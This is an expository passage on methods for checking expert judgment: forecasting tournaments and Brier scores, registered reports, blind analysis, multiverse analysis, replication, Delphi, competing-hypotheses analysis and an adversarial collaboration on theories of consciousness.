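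The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores $(0.9-1)^2 + (0.1-0)^2 = 0.02$ if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. If your real probability is $p$ and you announce $q$, the score you can expect is

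$$2(q-p)^2 + 2p(1-p)$$

The first term is zero when you announce the probability you believe, and the second doesn't depend on what you announce. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect to score 0.42 if she says so and 0.60 if she says it is certain.

Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned people to receive about 45 minutes of training or none, and to work alone or in teams. The training taught people to ask how often similar things had happened before, to average estimates from different sources, and to watch for overconfidence. After the first year, the researchers put 60 of the best forecasters into five teams of their own and called them superforecasters. The table gives average Brier scores in the second year for questions that stayed open at least a month.

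| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Team members did better than people working alone at every stage. They shared news articles and explained their reasons to each other, and those who commented more tended to be more accurate. Training made less difference, and by the last week trained teams were no better than untrained ones. Some of the "untrained" forecasters had received a different kind of training the year before, which may hide part of the effect. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over four years of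 tournaments. That is a good result for so little training, but it would only lower a score of 0.40 to between 0.36 and 0.38.

The superforecasters' lead is harder to interpret because the researchers chose them for their records rather than at random. Their results didn't fall back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if they had merely been lucky. But we can't tell how much of their success came from working together. The experiments also don't show how much keeping score helps by itself, because all the forecasters could see their own scores.

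The forecasters were volunteers with university degrees, and *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that they were above average in intelligence and political knowledge. The questions they answered stayed open for about three months on average. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes such contests as a way to learn who gives more accurate probabilities "on which topics". The topic matters. For example, superforecasters in the tournament on existential risk underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

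### Deciding to publish before anyone knows the result

Readers of scientific journals see only the results that somebody chose to publish. Suppose psychologists test 100 hypotheses, of which 40 are true. Their tests give a positive result for 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones, so they get 32 correct positive results and 3 mistaken ones. If journals publish all of these and only two of the 65 negative results, about 95% of published results will be positive, and readers won't be able to tell that most of the tests came out negative.

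False alarms become more likely if researchers measure several things and report only one that gives a positive result. With five independent measurements, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. The psychologists would then get about 14 false alarms instead of 3, and about 30% of their positive results would be wrong.

In a registered report, reviewers judge the question and the plan, and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. The researchers therefore have little to gain from hunting for a positive result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The result was positive in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

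Nobody assigned papers to the two groups at random. Researchers may choose a registered report when they doubt an idea or want to repeat a study they don't trust, which could explain some of the gap. But it can't easily explain the 96%. Even if every hypothesis that psychologists tested were true, tests that detect 80% of true effects would support only 80% of them. Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports are less affected by selective publication and contain fewer false alarms, which probably explains much of the gap.

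A lower share of positive results in Registered Reports doesn't prove that those results are more often correct. O'Mahony (2023) notes in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* that there has been relatively little evidence on whether the format reduces bias as intended. The format also doesn't protect against a bad questionnaire that reviewers approved.

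### Hiding the answer from the analyst

Even an honest researcher may look hard for mistakes when a result surprises her and stop looking when it comes out as she expected. In a blind analysis, she can't see the result until she has finished choosing how to calculate it. Physicists at Fermilab, near Chicago, did this when they measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Two people outside the team set the experiment's clock to a secret frequency, without which the team couldn't calculate the final answer. The team opened the envelope containing the frequency in 2021, after agreeing on the analysis.

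Physicists rarely analyse the same data both blind and unblinded, so it is hard to say how much error blinding prevents. There is better evidence for a related practice in medicine, keeping assessors from knowing which treatment each patient received. In 2012 Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected 21 trials in which some assessors knew the treatment and others didn't. The assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average.

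Blinding doesn't help when the fault is in the equipment. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy analysed their data blind and still found that neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light. The main cause was a badly connected fibre-optic cable, which distorted the timing.

### Trying every reasonable analysis

A blinded researcher still has to choose an analysis, and the many-analyst studies suggest that an equally honest expert might choose a different one. One team can deal with this by running all the reasonable analyses and reporting every result. Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson did this in 2020 with the claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people, supposedly because people take those storms less seriously.

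They identified 1,728 reasonable analyses, which differed, for example, in which storms they left out and how they adjusted for storm damage. Most results were in the claimed direction, but only 37 were statistically significant. If the names made no difference, about 5% of the analyses, or 86, would reach significance by chance on average. So the original finding depended heavily on the particular analysis chosen.

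The 1,728 results all come from the same storms, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Somebody also has to decide which analyses are reasonable. A researcher who wanted to discredit a true finding could add a thousand poor analyses that fail to detect it, and a reader who looked only at the percentages might be convinced.

### Doing the study again

If a result was a fluke of one sample, reanalysing that sample may never reveal this, but repeating the study with new people probably will. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, April 2026) reports attempts to repeat 274 positive findings from 164 papers in 54 journals. The new studies were typically large enough to have a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as big as the one originally reported. They replicated 151 findings, or 55%. Counted by paper, the figure was 49%.

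A failed replication doesn't prove that the original claim was false. The effect may be real but much smaller, in which case the chance of detecting it was well below 99.6%, or it may occur only in some circumstances. *Registered Reports*, an early article in favour of the format, argues that failures are useful partly because they help researchers learn when an effect occurs. It also says that scientists have few incentives to replicate studies or report negative results.

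One good replication can greatly change how confident you should be in a claim. Suppose you give a claim a 50% chance of being true, and a replication would succeed 90% of the time if it is true and 2.5% of the time if it is false. Success should raise your probability to 97%, and failure should lower it to 9%. These numbers assume that the original study and the replication don't share a fault. If a survey question misled the first thousand people, it will probably mislead the next thousand too, and the replication will succeed even if the claim is false.

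### A study of rigour that broke its own rules

In 2023, Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues appeared to show that careful methods could make replication failures rare. In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, they described how four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects and tried to repeat each other's results. They reported that 86% of the attempts succeeded, and credited large samples, openness about methods, and preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

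*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. According to Jessica Hullman's *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), a critique from Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer had prompted an investigation that lasted more than seven months. The retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), says the paper falsely claimed that its authors had preregistered the measures and analyses behind its main conclusion. The notice also mentions incomplete reporting and "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". All the authors agreed to the retraction because of the false statements about preregistration, but they disputed the other concerns.

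The laboratories had preregistered their individual experiments but not a rule for judging the project as a whole, so they could decide what counted as high replicability after seeing the results. Registered plans help prevent this only if someone reads them, and the reviewers evidently didn't stop it, though they could have compared the paper with the plans.

Despite the retraction, the practices may still be useful and the 16 effects may still be real. But the study had no comparison group of laboratories working without the practices, so even if it had been carried out flawlessly, it would have had trouble showing that they caused the high success rate. The four teams might have picked effects that were easy to repeat.

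### Delphi and competing hypotheses

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to make better use of expert panels. Panel members answer a question anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again, usually for several rounds. Because the answers are anonymous, a junior member can disagree with a famous one, and anyone can change their mind, without embarrassment.

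Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi around 2000. Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of people's separate answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. These results are encouraging, but the counts don't show how large the improvements were, and many of the studies tested students on general-knowledge questions.

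Mellers and colleagues also tried something close to Delphi in the first year of their tournament. Some forecasters worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts. Among forecasters with probability training, the average score in the last week of a question was 0.29 for those working entirely alone, 0.23 for those who could see other forecasts, and 0.19 for those in teams. Seeing other forecasts helped, and also discussing the reasons behind them seems to have helped more.

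Mellers and colleagues note the danger of herding. Panel members may move towards the middle answer because it is the middle answer. Agreement among 18 of 20 experts at the end of a Delphi exercise is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement in the first round, before they saw what anyone else thought.

Intelligence agencies use a different method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer of the CIA devised in the 1970s. The analyst makes a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and marks which evidence is inconsistent with which hypotheses. She then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. This should stop her from collecting support for her favourite theory while ignoring that the same evidence fits the others just as well.

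The table can mislead an analyst who only counts the marks. Suppose she is investigating a warehouse fire. Three details are each 0.8 times as likely if the fire was arson as if it was an accident, and a fourth, petrol on the floor, is 20 times as likely. She counts three marks against arson and one against an accident, so she concludes that the fire was an accident. But if the four details are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of arson by $0.8^3 \times 20$, which is about 10.

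In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared intelligence analysts who had recently learned Heuer's method with others from the same cohort who hadn't. The analysts who used it were slightly less accurate. With simple arithmetic, the researchers cut the average error by 61%. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged the results across analysts. The study tested only 50 analysts on one artificial task, so Heuer's method may do better elsewhere. But agencies recommended it for decades without good evidence that it works.

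### Rivals who design a test together

Scientists mostly test their own theories, and this is a particular problem in the study of consciousness. Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?* describes research from 2022 which found that you could predict which theory a study would support from its design alone. A rival is more likely than a colleague to notice flaws in such a design. In an adversarial collaboration, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed, opponents plan a study together and agree beforehand what the possible results would mean.

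*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the most ambitious attempt so far. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. A sudden burst of activity, called ignition, marks the broadcast. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters think the relevant network is mainly at the back of the brain.

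The two sides and a group of neutral researchers agreed on three predictions for each theory and on what would count as failure. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan. The neutral researchers then showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and made-up letters. Each picture stayed on the screen for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Depending on the participant's group, the researchers recorded brain activity with a scanner, magnetic sensors, or electrodes that doctors had placed inside the skulls of people with epilepsy.

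They also took precautions similar to those in a blind analysis. They used a third of the scanner and magnetic data to refine their methods, then fixed the methods and applied them to the rest. They largely kept the theorists away from collecting and analysing the data, but ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), the team's own account of the project, lists Melanie Boly, a supporter of integrated information theory, as head of one of the sites that recorded from electrodes.

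| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what someone sees? | Expected it in the prefrontal cortex. It revealed whether the picture was a face or an object, but mostly not which way a face was turned. | Expected the back of the brain to be enough. It was, and adding prefrontal data didn't help. |
| What happens while the picture stays on the screen? | Expected a prefrontal burst when it appears and another when it disappears. Only the first occurred. | Expected activity at the back to last as long as the picture. It did at some electrodes. |
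| Which areas become synchronised? | Expected brief links between prefrontal and visual areas. The agreed measure didn't find them, though a later exploratory one did. | Expected lasting links within the back of the brain. There were only brief ones. |

The missing second burst was the most serious problem for workspace theory. People's experience clearly changed when the picture disappeared, but in the agreed analysis none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the expected pair of bursts. Electrodes in visual areas did respond to the disappearance, so the method could evidently detect such responses. The most serious problem for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony, since its supporters think connections between neurons determine what we experience.

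Neither side abandoned its theory. Boly, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, defending integrated information theory, said that the results supported two of their three predictions. They noted that only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered for the third, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, and suggested that they might have predicted synchrony at the wrong frequency. Dehaene (2026), in *L'ignition, une signature cérébrale de l'accès à la conscience*, was still teaching that ignition is a key prediction of workspace theory and a sign of conscious access. The strong prefrontal response when a picture appeared gives some support to this view, but it doesn't explain the lack of a response when the picture disappeared.

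The design left both sides room to do this. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment tested claims about where and when things happen in the brain, and that a theorist could revise those claims while keeping the theory's mathematical or computational core. The two sides had agreed on what would count against each prediction, but not on a formula for combining the results into a verdict. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and called for such a formula. *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (2025), the plan for another adversarial collaboration, proposes a way to combine evidence from several experiments into one measure of support for each theory.

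Kahneman had warned the team that the results wouldn't change the theorists' minds. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* reports that he thought such projects could still be valuable, because other people might change theirs. That seems right, since a student with no theory to defend can reasonably become less confident of both. She can also see what each side predicted in advance, so she will notice if it later changes its prediction. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues have since published *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026), which describes plans to test the two theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from brain areas they can rarely reach in people.

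We can't tell from a single case how much error adversarial collaboration prevents. This one was also slow, taking seven years from the team's first meeting to publication. Rivals may also share blind spots. Both sides here accepted the same brain measurements, and *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a paper from October 2026, argues that the project's main lesson concerns those measurements and not the theories.

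### Questions with outcomes and questions without

Scoring people's judgments works only if someone eventually finds out the answer. A drug panel can score its members' forecasts of how many patients will have liver damage in the next trial, and give more weight to members who forecast well. But nobody can score opinions about the surgeon and the visitor.

Registered reports, blind analysis and replication require data, but researchers can use them without already knowing the right answer, as they did when studying consciousness. These practices are also useful for the factual parts of a moral question, such as how much pigs suffer in medical experiments.

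Other practices need neither outcomes nor new data. People can write down their answers before discussing them, so that they know how much they agreed before influencing each other. They can ask an opponent to look for the weakest step in an argument. They can also work out how the conclusion changes under each reasonable set of premises, much as Simonsohn and his colleagues did for hurricane data. Readers should know, for example, if an argument against using pigs in experiments succeeds only on one disputed theory of wellbeing.

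The easiest practice is to say in advance what would change your mind. Before a trial of 6,000 people, a drug panel might write that it will vote against the medicine if more than three patients develop liver failure. If four do, the members can still argue that one of the cases doesn't count, but everyone will know that they have changed their rule.

Maya can do something similar, although no trial will test her view. She thinks doctors should do whatever saves the most lives, even if that means killing a healthy visitor. Before she talks to an AI adviser, she could write down that she would give up this principle if it required a doctor to kill her own child to save two strangers. The adviser would point out that it does. Maya would then have to give up the principle or admit that she had been wrong about what would change her mind. Either way she would learn something about her views,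 but neither she nor the adviser could check whether she had moved closer to the truth.
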